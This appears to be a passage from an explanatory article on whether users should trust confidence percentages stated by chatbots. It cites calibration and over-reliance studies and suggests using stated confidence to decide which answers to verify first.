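Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise figure too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. A figure like "87% confidence" looks like a measurement, but rewording the request can change it by several points. Models also tend to give round numbers. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the confidence figures from models without special reasoning training were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

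People may also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Fregosi and colleagues used labels partly because earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. But people in their experiment still gave up right answers when wrong advice was labeled high confidence, so the precision of numbers can't be the only cause of over-reliance. None of these experiments compared a number with a label for the same advice, so it remains unclear whether numbers make over-reliance worse.

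Without a confidence number, a chatbot would still sound sure because its prose is fluent. Users can at least test a number if they later find out which answers were right. Rounding it to the nearest ten would lose little information and make it look less exact.

The safest way to use a model's stated confidence is to decide which answers to check first. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, only about four of DeepSeek's 90 right answers had lower stated confidence than a typical wrong one. Someone with time to check 20 of the 99 answers would probably have found most of the nine mistakes by starting with the least confident answers. Answers with high stated confidence still need checking when a mistake could do serious harm. When DeepSeek wrote 100 short biographical claims, Wikipedia contradicted five of them, and one of the five had a stated confidence of at least 90%.
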